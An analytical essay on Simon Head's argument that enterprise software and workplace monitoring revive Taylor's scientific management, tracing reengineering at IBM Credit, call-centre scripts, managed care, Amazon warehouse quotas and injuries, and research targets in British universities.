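# Simon Head on Computer Business Systems and the Return of Taylorism

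## Taylor, reengineering and Head's argument

Simon Head, a British writer on work and technology, argues that the software large organisations now run on has revived scientific management and carried it into offices, hospitals and universities. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor developed this method of factory control, also called Taylorism, in the 1880s and 1890s. Managers split a job into timed steps, fix the fastest way to do each step, and require workers to follow it. Head thinks networked computers let managers treat a call-centre agent or a doctor much as Taylor treated a machinist. He also argues that the widening gap between workers' output and their pay is intended. In a passage of his book *Mindless* that Hughey (2014) highlights in *'Mindless' can be pretty depressing*, he calls the gap "the desired outcome of this regime".

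Head came to academic life from journalism, according to the economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2014), in *The Programmed Prospect Before Us*, a review of *Mindless*. He has been a senior fellow at New York University's Institute for Public Knowledge and a senior member of St Antony's College, Oxford, and has directed programmes for the New York Review of Books Foundation. His argument grew over two decades, much of it in the Review itself:

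- "The New Ruthless Economy" (1996), an essay in The New York Review of Books on new production methods in factories, banks and insurance companies.
- *The New Ruthless Economy* (2003), a book that reuses the title and adds call centres and medicine. It draws on ten years of visits to American workplaces, according to the publisher's abstract of Head's book.
- "Inside the Leviathan" (2004), an essay on Wal-Mart.
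- "They're Micromanaging Your Every Move" (2007), in The New York Review of Books, on white-collar and professional work.
- "The Threat to British Universities" (2011), in The New York Review of Books, on the numerical targets that British governments set for academic research.
- *Mindless: Why Smarter Machines Are Making Dumber Humans* (2014), the book in which he brings these cases under one name.
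- "Big Brother Goes Digital" (2018), in The New York Review of Books, on people analytics, the collection and analysis of data on employees' movement, speech and contacts. He calls one version of it "a late variant of scientific management".

He seems to have published nothing on the subject since. In November 2025, the 2018 essay was still the newest entry on his page at The New York Review of Books, though the page lacks the 1996 essay, so it is incomplete.

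### Taylor's method

Taylor set out his procedure in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). The investigator finds ten or fifteen men who are especially skilful at a job, preferably each at a different firm and in different parts of the country. He studies the exact series of motions each man makes and the tools he uses. He times every motion with a stop-watch and picks the quickest way of making it. Then he throws out the slow and useless motions and joins the rest into a single series, the "one best way", which replaces the ten or fifteen methods the men had used.

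The knowledge in that series comes from workmen. Taylor collects it from the best of them and gives it to managers, who then own the method and teach it to everyone else. He thought a workman could not do this for himself. Even one with the education for it, he wrote, spends his whole day doing the job, and a time study needs two people, one to work and one to hold the watch.

The last step is enforcement, for which Taylor used "functional foremen", supervisors who each watched one aspect of the work. Head sees the tracking devices in Amazon's warehouses as their successors. Close supervision also served to stop "soldiering", in which workers deliberately slowed down to protect themselves from higher quotas.

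Head describes the method in nearly the same terms. In a passage of *Mindless* that the Sudo Room website reprints, experts break tasks into subtasks, "usually measured in seconds", find the fastest way to do each, and reassemble them into a process that employees must follow. He and Taylor disagree about what the procedure is for. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) promised "maximum prosperity" to employer and employee alike, with higher wages than men of the same class usually earned. He counted the education of the workman and "intimate friendly cooperation" with managers among the four elements of his system. Head calls Taylorism the division of labour "pushed to its logical extreme" and says it results in deskilling, meaning that redesigned jobs require less knowledge and judgment. The procedure supports Head's view on skill, since a worker who must copy a fixed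 series of motions has little left to decide. It does not determine pay, because who gets the proceeds of higher output depends on bargaining.

Brand (2005) points out in *Working in the digital age*, a review of Head's 2003 book, that Henry Ford's engineers sometimes denied any debt to Taylor. Yet they too timed every operation and left the operator as little to do as possible. The moving assembly line then enforced the pace for everyone on it. Skidelsky reports that, as a result, the labour needed to build a Model T fell from 12.5 man-hours to 1.33.

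### Into the office

William Henry Leffingwell, an admirer of Taylor, applied the method to clerks. He concentrated on mail-order firms, whose staff opened letters and filled orders all day. In Head's main example, as Brand retells it, Leffingwell studied how clerks opened the mail and cut the motions from 13 to 6, which doubled output to 200 items an hour. Clerks passed any order or payment that did not fit the routine to an expert, so they made almost no judgments of their own.

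Taylor's methods moved into services before the 1920s, the decade given by Skidelsky and suggested by the 1925 book by Leffingwell that Brand cites. Leffingwell (1917), in *Scientific office management*, had already reported the results of applying Taylor's system to offices. Taylor also admired the bricklaying research of Frank Gilbreth, whose 1911 book *Motion Study* has an introduction describing an experiment with women who folded and sealed circular letters. A first crude rearrangement of their movements "immediately doubled the output". Enthusiasts for the method supplied these figures, and neither example shows how long the gains lasted.

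Opening envelopes suited Taylor's method because the clerk repeated the same few motions thousands of times. Most office work is less repetitive, and no moving line set its pace. A supervisor could time telephone calls or the filing of documents, but Brand explains that doing so was cumbersome. In his 2018 essay, Head illustrates the problem with an example from the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's *The Managed Heart* (1983). Airline managers wanted to control every smile of their stewardesses, but they were not on the planes, so they had to rely on passengers' reports and the occasional spy.

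Computers alone did not change this much. American firms had been spending heavily on information systems for years by 1990, and the systems made up almost 40 per cent of all capital spending in 1987. But Thomas Davenport and James Short, two specialists in business computing, found in *The New Industrial Engineering* (1990) that most firms had used the technology "to hasten work rather than to transform it", and that industrial engineers had made far less headway in offices than in factories.

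On Head's account, computer networks made the difference. Once employees work on connected screens, the system can record when each step starts and ends, so the manager no longer needs someone with a watch to time the work. Workflow software, which passes a case from one desk to the next in a set order, gives offices something like the assembly line they had lacked. Head calls the result "white-collar industrialisation". The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *So, who is hitting your keys?* (2004) noted the phrase and thought the book's polemical bias spoiled an otherwise acute analysis. Brand observes that Shoshana Zuboff had already written, in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), that the logic of scientific management dominated workplace automation throughout the twentieth century. Head's contribution was to trace that logic through a management programme whose founders said they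 had broken with it.

### Reengineering

The founding text of the reengineering programme was *Reengineering the Corporation: A Manifesto for Business Revolution* (1993), by the consultants Michael Hammer and James Champy. They argued that companies since Adam Smith's day had divided work into simple tasks and spread these across departments. In their view, putting computers into such a company only speeds up a bad arrangement. They wanted managers to start from scratch, ask what result the customer needs, and redesign the whole chain of work around what information technology can do. Their showcase was IBM's credit subsidiary, where one employee with a computer replaced several departments of specialists.

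In a 1996 essay, Head put the book's sales at nearly two million copies. Hammer later cited two 1994 surveys in which 75 to 80 per cent of America's largest companies had begun reengineering. Large accounting firms ran those surveys at a time when such firms were selling this kind of advice, and a company could apply the fashionable term to almost any reorganisation. The figures are therefore better evidence of enthusiasm for reengineering than of how much work had changed.

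Head did not see reengineering as a revolution. He wrote that insurance companies had been doing it in some form since at least the late 1960s. It boomed in the 1990s because software had become good enough to do the work of large numbers of employees, and because Hammer and Champy were good at marketing. He concluded from their case studies that the software packages were the "real stars". Just as Ford had replaced skilled craftsmen with rows of machines, the reengineers had put the skills of specialist clerks and middle managers into desktop computer programs.

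Head also saw Taylor's distribution of power in reengineering. A few executives and technologists design the new process, under someone Hammer and Champy call the "czar", and everyone else adapts. Few of the service companies in their cases had unions to object. Hammer wrote that slapping the wrists of resisters "instead of breaking their legs" was a sign of weakness.

An obvious objection is that Hammer and Champy recombined the tasks Taylor had separated. If Taylorism is essentially the division of labour, then reengineering is its opposite, and Head's phrase about the division of labour at its "logical extreme" counts against him. His case is stronger if Taylorism is essentially what he describes in the 2018 essay, where workers follow precise, standardised routines that managers set and rigorously monitor. An employee who handles a whole credit application may have a broader job than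 the clerks she replaced and still decide less than they did. Whether she does is an empirical question about each system.

Head acknowledges that something has changed since Taylor. He writes in his 2003 book that Ford and Taylor mostly wanted to control workers' bodily movements, whereas their successors want to control the mind as well (quoted in Spinuzzi's 2004 blog post *The New Ruthless Economy*).

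Some of the best support for Head's reading comes from Davenport and Short, who studied nineteen companies and recommended redesigning work around computers. They presented their programme as a successor to Taylor's and put "industrial engineering" in their paper's title. They wrote that systems analysis, the discipline behind most business software, "draws heavily" on Taylor's way of decomposing work. But they argued that Taylor improved single tasks in a fairly stable world, while modern firms have to improve whole processes that cross departments, and that making each task more efficient may slow the whole process. They also said that information technology can either give employees more freedom or subject them to more control, and that companies often neglected the quality of working life when they set their goals. Head would agree with most of that. According to Skidelsky, he blames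 business culture for the outcome, not technology as such.

### What a Computer Business System is

Head changed his name for the software as he went along. In the 2007 essay he used a term from the industry, "enterprise systems", and named IBM, SAP and Oracle as the leading suppliers. In *Mindless* he writes of Computer Business Systems, or CBSs. Skidelsky quotes his account of their three parts:

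- Networks that connect the workstation of every employee, or group of employees, to every other.
- "Data warehouses", stores of information large enough for managers to monitor what employees do in real time and to compare it with targets.
- Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists, so that a less trained person, or the machine alone, can reach a similar decision.

The trade has a narrower term, enterprise resource planning (ERP). A company can buy an ERP package from SAP or Oracle to run finance, orders, stock and personnel on shared data and set procedures. The package can form part of a CBS, but Head's term also covers the software that gives a call-centre agent a script, the device that times a warehouse worker, and the guidelines an insurer's staff use to overrule a doctor. Managers use all of these to organise, direct and monitor work.

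This breadth lets Head see a resemblance that he would miss by studying any one product. It also makes his thesis difficult to test, because evidence about warehouses is of little use in judging hospitals, even if both have a "CBS". Head himself distinguishes between them in the 2007 essay, where he credits these systems with enormous productivity gains in making and distributing goods. There, a manager can trace a late delivery to a bottleneck in one warehouse. He objects to using the systems for treating patients, teaching students or hiring staff, which the designers must first reduce to steps and outcomes that a computer can handle.

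Head explains the damage by distinguishing process, the prescribed sequence of operations, from practice, the unwritten skill and knowledge that people bring to the work. A CBS can hold only process, and Head complains that process "pushes 'practice' aside". Skidelsky admires the book but thinks Head is too ready here to take the claims of engineering manuals for reality, and wishes he had talked to the designers or worked undercover in a warehouse. The criticism is fair, particularly of the definition, because a manual describes the control that a system is supposed to give managers, and employees have long worked around such controls.

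### From air defence to airline seats

Head traces the management side of a CBS to Taylor and the technology to the armed forces. He told the Bloomberg journalist Manuela Hoelterhoff that he had not realised the military connection until he wrote *Mindless*. The systems came "partly out of World War II and the Cold War", he said, from the need to manage huge military formations and the American nuclear forces. They let a commander see his whole sector in real time. Asked how the technology reached civilian life, Head said that American Airlines' reservation system "was the first in 1962".

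The military connection is real, but the airline reservation system Sabre descends from air defence, not from the command of nuclear forces that Head described to Hoelterhoff. *Sabre*, IBM's history of the system, begins in 1953, when an IBM salesman happened to sit next to the president of American Airlines on a flight. IBM was then working on SAGE, an air-defence network for the US Air Force, in which radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to a central computer that compared them with the known positions of friendly aircraft. The salesman later said that SAGE "was the only precedent we had". Sabre used the same arrangement for seats. Agents' consoles around the country sent requests to a computer centre in New York State, and the average time for a booking fell from 90 minutes to a few seconds.

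Head's date of 1962 for Sabre is defensible but early. A technical account, *experiences with an airline reservation system using tpf*, also gives 1962 as the year American implemented the system. Sabre, now a separate company, says the system was fully operational only in 1964, and the Computer History Museum's *Mainframes in Daily Life* dates tests to 1960 and the full takeover of American's reservations to 1964. 1962 probably marks the start of a gradual introduction. The museum also states that Sabre was not the first computerised reservation system, so Head's claim that it was "first" holds only if he meant the first civilian offshoot of the military networks. He also told Hoelterhoff that the early system took in data from travel agents, but agents had to telephone their bookings to the airline until American began putting terminals in their offices in 1976.

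These slips matter less than the fact that Sabre tracked seats and passengers. The histories by IBM and Sabre don't mention anyone using it to time the clerks at the consoles. The system's military origins therefore explain how a company came to have a live, central picture of its business. Using that picture to monitor employees was a separate decision, and managers had been trying to monitor them with stop-watches since long before SAGE.

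## How the software takes over decisions

Sabre kept count of seats and left the clerk to deal with the passenger. The software that worries Head also decides what the employee should do in each case, such as what interest rate to quote, what to tell a caller, or whether an insurer will pay for a treatment. His best worked example is IBM Credit, which lent money to customers buying IBM's products. He wrote about it in 1996, eighteen years before *Mindless*, and had already described most of what he later called a CBS.

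### IBM Credit

Before the redesign, an application for credit passed on paper through several specialist departments. Head writes in The New York Review of Books that one department logged the application, another added any special conditions for that client, a third set the interest rate, and a fourth put everything into a "quote letter" for the salesman and his customer. In *Le Reengineering*, a reading note on the French edition of Hammer and Champy's book, Mosneron Dupin counts five steps and a wait of 6 to 15 days, long enough for a customer to borrow elsewhere. Managers first tried adding a control desk that could tell salesmen how far their applications had got, but this made the wait longer.

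Then two managers followed an application through every department. The work itself took only ninety minutes, according to Lumen Learning's textbook account, *Back to IBM Credit Corporation*. The rest of the delay came from passing the application between specialists. Even if Taylorist methods had doubled every specialist's speed, they would have saved only 45 minutes.

IBM Credit replaced the specialists with generalists called "deal structurers", each of whom handles an application from arrival to quote letter. They rely on all three parts of a CBS. The network brings the whole file to one screen, so nobody has to carry it down the corridor. The database supplies the information the departments used to consult separately. The expert system applies the specialists' rules, so someone who could not have priced a loan unaided can quote a rate. Head's "data warehouses" are also meant for monitoring,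 but neither he nor Mosneron Dupin mentions anyone watching the deal structurers.

In Head's version, the software handles nearly every question and a team of specialists takes the few exceptional cases. In Hammer and Champy's scheme, as Mosneron Dupin summarises it, the computer handles simple applications by itself, while deal structurers take the moderately difficult ones and bring in specialist advisers for the hard ones. This is better for the deal structurer than Head suggests, since the dullest applications never reach her and she keeps a part in the hardest. But it may not last, because each rule a programmer adds can move more applications from her to the computer.

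Managers at Bell Atlantic, a telephone company, planned for this from the start. In *Multiple personalities*, a study of the arguments about reengineering, Pruijt (1998) retells the case from Hammer and Champy's book. The company first gave a single team the whole job of connecting customers to their chosen long-distance carriers. It then replaced the team with one caseworker using new technology. In the last step, customers would do the work themselves, and the company expected its labour cost to fall by 93 per cent.

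Head reports that productivity at IBM Credit rose "one hundred times". Hammer and Champy were counting applications. They wrote that the number handled rose a hundredfold and the turnaround fell to four hours, with slightly fewer staff. If so, Head's conversion to output per worker is reasonable, but the figure is hard to believe. If each application had taken ninety minutes of labour and the specialists had been busy, their successors would now be spending less than a minute on each. That could happen if the computer approved almost everything alone, or if the specialists had had very little to do. IBM Credit would also have needed a hundred times as many applications, and faster answers seem unlikely to have attracted that many. *IBM Credit Revisited* (2020), a critical rereading of the case, argues that additional factors probably contributed to the improvement. The four-hour turnaround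 is easier to believe, because removing the hand-offs is enough to explain it.

### Procedures off the shelf

IBM Credit designed its own process, and Hammer and Champy had told managers to start from scratch. Head's 2003 book, in a passage reproduced in Carrigan's *technological drivers of institutional isomorphism*, describes the newer advice, which was to buy a finished process from an ERP vendor such as SAP or Oracle instead of designing one. Chris Deacon, an ERP specialist at the consultancy Computer Science Corporation, said that SAP sells "best-practice business processes" rather than software. Davenport, who had co-written the 1990 paper on redesigning work around computers, now observed that companies "start from what is possible or easily accomplished in SAP, Oracle or PeopleSoft".

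A package of this kind comes with a set order of steps for tasks such as making a purchase. It fixes who may request the goods, who must approve them above a certain sum, and which document must be in the system before anyone can release the payment. A firm can change many of the settings, but changes cost money and can complicate every later upgrade. Firms therefore have a good reason to keep the standard version and adapt their staff to it.

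Head worries about the people who write that standard version. Their choices will "shape the ways in which millions of workers do their jobs", and he is struck that neither SAP's admirers nor Davenport, despite his earlier misgivings, minded giving a small group of designers so much power. The comparison with Taylor is good here. Taylor taught his "one best way" to the workers of whoever had hired him, while a software vendor can sell its "best practice" to thousands of firms at once, including competitors.

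Pruijt quotes a 1995 *Wired* article that said reengineering appealed to executives because they could "program" the corporation instead of giving orders. But when a company buys packaged software, an outsider has written much of that program and the executives must work within it too, which makes it less clear who is in charge.

How much judgment workers lose to the software depends on the job. A clerk who processes invoices may never have had much say in the order of approvals. The stakes are higher when software is designed to direct a conversation or a diagnosis in the same way.

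### Scripts and protocols

A digital script is the on-screen wording, or series of steps, that an employee must follow with a customer. In the call centres described in Head's 2003 book, scripts dictate the exact words agents use in reply to customers. They leave no room for further explanation or for an unusual problem, according to a 2004 review of the book in The New York Review of Books. This control goes further than at IBM Credit, where the software worked out the terms of the deal but nobody seems to have told the deal structurer how to talk about it.

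Clerks at one large American health plan also had a limit of 225 seconds for each conversation. The plan paid them bonuses for dissuading callers from asking to see a doctor. Such bonuses would make little sense if the script controlled everything, so the clerks did keep some discretion, and management gave them a reason to use it against the patient.

Doctors were in a similar position. Some saw more than seventy patients a day, for an average of eight minutes each. The health plans practised managed care, in which the insurer controls which treatment it will pay for, and used what Head calls "decision-making algorithms" to set how long a patient should stay in hospital, how long the doctor should spend with him and which treatments he should receive. American health care had one manager for every four physicians in 1980 and one for every physician by 2001. Managers did not prescribe anything,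 so doctors still formally made the decisions, but managers limited what the plan would reimburse.

The same review describes Iliad, a diagnostic program that covered some 900 diseases and almost 14,000 symptoms and other signs, which panels of specialists had linked to the diseases. A physician's assistant could type in a version of the patient's account and get back a list of possible diagnoses. Of all these examples, Iliad comes closest to an expert system in Head's sense, but it takes the least control away from the doctor, who can ignore the list. An insurer's rule about hospital stays could be a one-page table and still constrain the doctor, because the insurer will not pay for the extra night. The authority that managers give the software's output matters much more than how sophisticated the software is.

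In a passage quoted by Skidelsky, Head writes that rich clients get bankers and doctors whose computers "supplement rather than replace" their skills, and that there are "no digital scripts at the Goldman Sachs private bank". The bank could presumably afford scripts, but it sells its clients the judgment of the person they are talking to.

Doctors often treat the same condition in different ways, and a protocol based on good evidence may well be better than the hurried judgment of a doctor with seventy patients to see. Head's objection is strongest where whoever writes the protocol also saves money when the patient goes home early.

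### Process and practice

Head argues that a rule written by experts does worse than the people it replaces because designers can capture process but not practice, the unwritten part of the job. The distinction owes much to *The Social Life of Information* (2000) by John Seely Brown, who had directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and the historian Paul Duguid. Head reviewed the book with two others in "They're Micromanaging Your Every Move" in 2007, according to his page at The New York Review of Books.

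Brown and Duguid thought that reengineers saw all work as process and overlooked practice. Their main example came from the anthropologist Julian Orr, who had followed Xerox's photocopier repair technicians. Xerox gave them manuals that led from an error code to a repair. But the machines kept failing in ways the manuals did not cover, so the technicians worked out what was wrong by swapping stories about earlier faults. They often did this over breakfast or lunch, which would look like wasted time on a chart of the repair process.

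In *The Culture of the New Capitalism*, which Head discussed in the same essay, Richard Sennett similarly complained that changes in the workplace "erode the value of accumulated experience". The blog post *Can Anyone do Anything about the Pathology of Today's Workplace?* (2007) quotes the passage.

Head's version is bleaker than Brown and Duguid's. They held that an organisation needs both process and practice, and that the official process worked only because technicians improvised. In *Mindless*, process drives practice out. If Brown and Duguid are right, a company that drives out practice should see its service get worse, and may change course.

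UPS, the delivery company, seems to have done so. It reengineered its rounds, sped up deliveries and increased supervision. Then it found that customers cared less about getting a parcel by 10:30 than about talking to the driver about what else UPS could do for them. UPS hired more drivers, gave them more time and supervised them less. The story comes from a 1995 report that Pruijt quotes and includes no figures, so it is at best an illustration. UPS was also anxious to please its customers, whereas a health plan may count it as a success when a clerk talks a caller, who has already paid, out of an appointment.

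The founders of reengineering later conceded part of the point. *Revisiting Reengineering*, in strategy+business, reports that the three most influential, Hammer, Davenport and Champy, apologised publicly from 1995 onwards. Hammer blamed his engineering background. He told an interviewer in 1996 that he had been "insufficiently appreciative of the human dimension", as quoted in Betke's *From the Dark Side of Productivity, Part 1 of 2*.

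### Is it Taylorism?

The deal structurer's job is broader than Taylor would have made it, but she follows rules that somebody else wrote into the program. Pruijt found that experts disagreed about whether reengineering as a whole broke with Taylor or directly continued his work. One group of researchers reviewed 248 articles and concluded that its principles were "no different" from Taylor's. Pruijt thinks much of the disagreement arises because "reengineering" has four meanings. It could refer to a management fad, a movement with Taylorist leanings, a euphemism for lay-offs, or any attempt to organise work around a whole business process. Nothing in the last meaning is Taylorist, but he suspects that people with other ideas about work avoided the label because of its other associations.

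Head finds a contradiction in Hammer and Champy's book that they never acknowledge. They write that reengineered companies want "people who will make up their own rules", but the solutions they recommend include expert systems that let generalists replace "highly trained" specialists, central computer controls over local offices, and "triage", which means splitting off the difficult cases and sending them to specialists. IBM Credit used expert systems and triage. Leffingwell's mail-order clerks were also using triage when they passed an odd order to an expert.

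Pruijt calls a programme "neo-Taylorism" if managers streamline operations from the top, adopt typical Taylorist solutions without seeing a problem in them, and say that workers' jobs have become richer. He avoids plain "Taylorism" because some redesigns give employees more decisions to make. In Hammer and Champy's scheme, though, this added discretion is a by-product, and the redesign can succeed without it.

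This is a sensible verdict on reengineering as a doctrine, and it mostly supports Head. It is weaker evidence about the jobs themselves, because the third test concerns what managers claim and Pruijt relied mainly on writing by consultants and academics. He says himself that finding out whether reengineered work is becoming more Taylorist would take careful observation on the shop floor, to assess how each change in a job affects skill and control.

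Spinuzzi (2004) objects that the new economy has borrowed some of Taylor's techniques without reproducing Taylorism. That seems right for IBM Credit, where managers moved knowledge from the specialists to the designers, as Taylor would have wished, but gave up the narrow, repeated task. Head can accept the objection with little change to his argument about decisions, which depends only on the transfer of knowledge. But he can't treat the Taylorist label as evidence that a job has become mindless.

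### The manual and the office

Skidelsky accepts that control systems have spread deep into the service sector, but he objects to Head's trust in the manuals, arguing that people are "notoriously recalcitrant". He points out that flight attendants at Cathay Pacific responded to a speed-up in 2012 by threatening "smile strikes". The objection is fairer to *Mindless* than to the 2003 book, for which Head spent years visiting workplaces.

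Studies of ERP systems in use give Skidelsky a good deal of support. In *Panoptic empowerment and reflective conformity in enterprise systems-enabled organizations*, Michael Elmes, Diane Strong and Olga Volkoff (2005) found that one company's system both empowered employees and controlled them. The shared database gave employees information that helped them do their work better, but it also made their work visible to people all over the company, who could then step in and control it. The system's built-in rules demanded more discipline from employees, but their conformity was hardly mindless, since they had to think hard about how their work fitted with everyone else's before the company got much benefit from the system. Still, knowing more about the process did not give them the authority to redesign it.

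In *Enacting Integrated Information Technology*, Marie-Claude Boudreau and Daniel Robey (2005) found more open resistance at a large government agency. Employees at first avoided the new ERP system as much as they could. Later, as they learned from colleagues and project leaders how it worked, they got around its constraints in ways nobody had intended. In *Routines as Shock Absorbers During Organizational Transformation*, Nicholas Berente, Kalle Lyytinen, Youngjin Yoo and colleagues (2016) describe a quieter response at NASA, where staff adjusted their local routines to absorb the new system's demands and kept their own work going.

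So a procedure in the software is a poor guide to what people do with it, at least in offices like these, where employees had months or years to learn the system's weak points. None of the three studies covered people who read from a script and have 225 seconds for each call, which leaves them far less time to invent workarounds.

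## How the systems time, rate and watch workers

Amazon's warehouse workers are Head's main example of monitoring. In the Amazon chapter of *Mindless*, which ZNetwork reprints, he writes that Amazon now rivals Walmart, which he considered the most ruthless corporation in America when he studied it in the early 2000s. He says both companies track employees minute by minute, keep raising targets until older and less dextrous workers fail, and dismiss people who collect too many "points". He calls Amazon's monitoring the most oppressive he has come across.

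### The loop

The process starts with a time study like Taylor's. Mark Onetto, Amazon's head of operations, described it to business students at the University of Virginia in 2009. Managers watch the line, draw a "process map", go back to look for waste, and draw a new map with faster times. A worker then carries a small computer, like a car's sat-nav, that shows her the route to a shelf and measures whether she gets there in the target time. If she falls behind, she gets a warning by text message. Head told Hoelterhoff that an overseer may tell a worker who finishes ten seconds late that she risks a demerit, and that enough demerits get her fired. Managers then raise the target, sometimes after a new time study and sometimes without explanation.

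One of Head's examples is a temporary worker in his fifties at Amazon's warehouse near Allentown, Pennsylvania. He had to pick 1,200 items in a ten-hour shift, or one every 30 seconds. He also walked 13 to 15 miles a day. At three miles an hour, the walking takes four to five hours, which leaves 15 to 17 seconds to find and handle each item. The picking forced him down on all fours between 250 and 300 times each day. Amazon fired him after writing him up for slowness. By then, only three of the hundred temporary workers who had started with him were left.

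Mark Zweifel, who was 22 and unloaded incoming stock in the same warehouse, learned after six months that his target had gone from 250 units an hour to 500, which cut his time for each unit from 14.4 seconds to 7.2. He kept up, but he saw older colleagues get written up and lose their jobs. Stephen Dallal, a picker, saw his target rise from 75 items an hour to 100 and then to 150. Dallal's early targets may have been lower partly because he was a beginner, and any employer might raise them as a worker learned the job. The sudden doubling of Zweifel's target is harder to explain that way.

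Head took these cases from newspapers. The account of the Allentown workers comes from Spencer Soper's 2011 series in the local *Morning Call*, and the account of the handheld computers from Sarah O'Connor's *Financial Times* report on a warehouse at Rugeley in England. A student who packed parcels at Augsburg in Germany described the job anonymously in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. Machines there checked each packer's hourly output, and six overseers watched the lines and noted who went to the toilet and why they had not used the nearest one. The accounts come from three countries and agree on many points, so one bad manager can't explain them. They are poor evidence of how common dismissals were, because workers with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter.

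Temperatures inside Amazon's Allentown warehouse passed 100 degrees Fahrenheit in the summer of 2011, and ambulances waited there on five hot days. In the reply Head quotes, the general manager, Vickie Mortimer, said that safety was Amazon's "number-one priority" and that the company had brought in 2,000 cooling bandannas. She does not mention the targets in the quoted passage.

### Pace and injury since *Mindless*

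*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), from the US Senate committee responsible for health and labour (HELP), provides much better evidence. Senator Bernie Sanders's majority staff held 135 interviews and obtained 285 documents from Amazon, including some of its internal injury research. GeekWire reports that Amazon objected that this was Sanders's report and that the committee had not issued it. The workers had responded to an appeal, so Amazon's own documents are stronger evidence than the interviews.

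In many Amazon warehouses, robots now bring the shelves to the pickers, who no longer walk for miles. Amazon filled the time this saved with more repetitions of the same movement. Workers in these buildings reported targets of 350 to 450 picks an hour, roughly three to four times the 120 in Head's example. People who put small packages through a sealing machine had to feed in one every six seconds.

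Amazon denies having "fixed quotas". It told the committee that it compares each worker with others doing the same job in the same building, and that the slowest five per cent may face discipline, though it dismisses very few. In its public reply to Sanders, Amazon adds that its expectations follow what a site's team achieves in a given week.

A target of this kind can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Workers who fear being in the bottom five per cent speed up, which raises the team's average and then the next target. Someone is still the slowest, so the pressure continues. The workers Taylor complained about could protect themselves by all working slowly together, but an Amazon picker who slows down alone drops to the bottom of the ranking. In 2020 this pressure was limited because automatic write-ups went only to people working at less than half the expected rate, but the committee's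 staff did not know whether that limit still applied.

Managers count idle time as well. One worker had 48 minutes of it in a morning and said he had made several trips to the toilet. His manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back, and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

Amazon staff disagreed about whether the pace injures people. In 2020 a team called Project Soteria examined 42 possible factors and found that injuries rose with the speed of work. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness. Amazon had stopped these write-ups in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and Soteria attributed part of a fall in injuries to the pause. The team asked to keep the pause, but senior managers refused and wanted proposals that would not hurt productivity.

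Neither finding proves that the discipline caused the injuries. A worker whose back already hurts may slow down, be written up for it and report the injury afterwards. Amazon also made other changes in March 2020, such as allowing unlimited unpaid time off.

A second team, Project Elderwand, estimated that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of lower-back injury rose, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. If each pick counts as one movement, someone working at 282 picks an hour, which Soteria gave as the current rate in 2020, would reach that limit in just under seven hours. Head's picker stayed below it with his 1,200 items, though he also had to walk and kneel. The committee's staff say that Amazon rejected the limit after testing its effect on "customer experience". Amazon says that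 the project was a pilot of forced breaks and that they proved ineffective.

Amazon responds mainly by citing its safety record. It says that between 2019 and 2023 its rate of recordable injuries in the United States fell by 28 per cent, and its rate of injuries that caused at least a day off work fell by 75 per cent, while deliveries got faster. But it attributes the faster deliveries to moving goods closer to customers. If so, the figures don't show how hard anyone works or whether pace causes injuries. The two sides also disagree about how high Amazon's injury rate is. The committee's staff put the rate at its warehouses more than 30 per cent above the industry average in 2023, whereas Amazon compares its large warehouses only with employers of over 1,000 people.

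A ruling in Washington state is stronger evidence for Amazon. According to the company, a judge heard six weeks of testimony, some of it about Soteria's flaws, and found that the state had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous. An appeal failed. Amazon's economists had also rejected Soteria's methods. A link between pace and injury still seems likely, since two of the company's own teams found signs of one, but nobody has established how large it is.

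Lawmakers have started by addressing the secrecy of quotas. A 2021 California law requires employers to tell warehouse workers in writing about any quota and the penalty for missing it. Fortune (2024) reported that the state had fined Amazon $5.9 million over two warehouses. Amazon appealed, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources managers. New York passed warehouse laws in 2022 and 2024. Its labour department opened an investigation into Amazon's Staten Island warehouse in November 2026, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*. The foundations support the union's campaign there.

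The European Data Protection Board's *Employee monitoring* reports that the French regulator fined Amazon €32 million, partly over three measures that Amazon took from workers' scanners. In December 2025, France's highest administrative court allowed all three and cut the fine to €15 million, according to the trade site PPC Land. The court still objected to Amazon keeping every worker's indicators for 31 days. One of the three measures, the "stow machine gun", flags a worker who scans two items within 1.25 seconds of each other, because scanning that fast may mean a mistake. Another counts only pauses longer than ten minutes. These measures don't match Head's description of a machine that beeps when a worker loses a few seconds, though Amazon's scanners may record other things.

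### Research by numbers

Head found the same sequence of target, measurement and penalty in the work of British academics. In his 2011 essay in The New York Review of Books, he blames the Balanced Scorecard, a method that the Harvard accountant Robert Kaplan and the consultant David Norton introduced in 1992. They saw that networked computers let managers track far more than quarterly finances. Managers could choose measures of customer relations, internal processes, finance, and "innovation and learning", and set targets for their staff on each one. These measures are called Key Performance Indicators (KPIs). In universities, the KPIs for "innovation and learning" became counts of publications, research grants and prizes.

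The government's Research Assessment Exercise graded each department's research every six or seven years. In 2008 departments entered 52,409 academics with four pieces of work each, over 200,000 items in all. Sixty-seven panels, usually of ten to twenty specialists, had to give every item one of four grades. Even with only one reader per item, each panellist had roughly 160 to 310 books and articles to read.

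Low grades cost a department research money, and it did not know in advance how much. In 2007 a friend of Head's at Oxford, who was struggling to finish a book that had been a lifetime's project, got pointed telephone calls from the colleague who supervised his submission. An estimated $120,000 was at stake. Richard Baggaley of Princeton University Press complained that the exercise was turning British academics away from ambitious books and toward safe journal articles.

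Academics differ from Amazon's pickers in that they mostly choose their own subjects, are judged by other academics, and face a deadline every six years rather than every 30 seconds. The Balanced Scorecard cannot be the origin of the universities' system, because Head dates that system to the late 1980s, before Kaplan and Norton's first article. He relies on testimony for the damage and offers no measure of whether British research got worse. But the testimony suggests that academics, like pickers, adjust their work to whatever managers count.

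The Research Excellence Framework has since replaced the 2008 exercise, with rounds in 2014 and 2021. Head declined to use the new name, which he called "Orwellian newspeak".

Texas A&M University applied a cruder measure to teaching. For 2008–09 it drew up a profit-and-loss account for each faculty member, setting salary and benefits against revenue from students' credit hours. Chester Dunning, a historian of Russia, cost $112,138 and brought in $85,275, a "loss" of $26,863. The university did not count his publications or any research grants.

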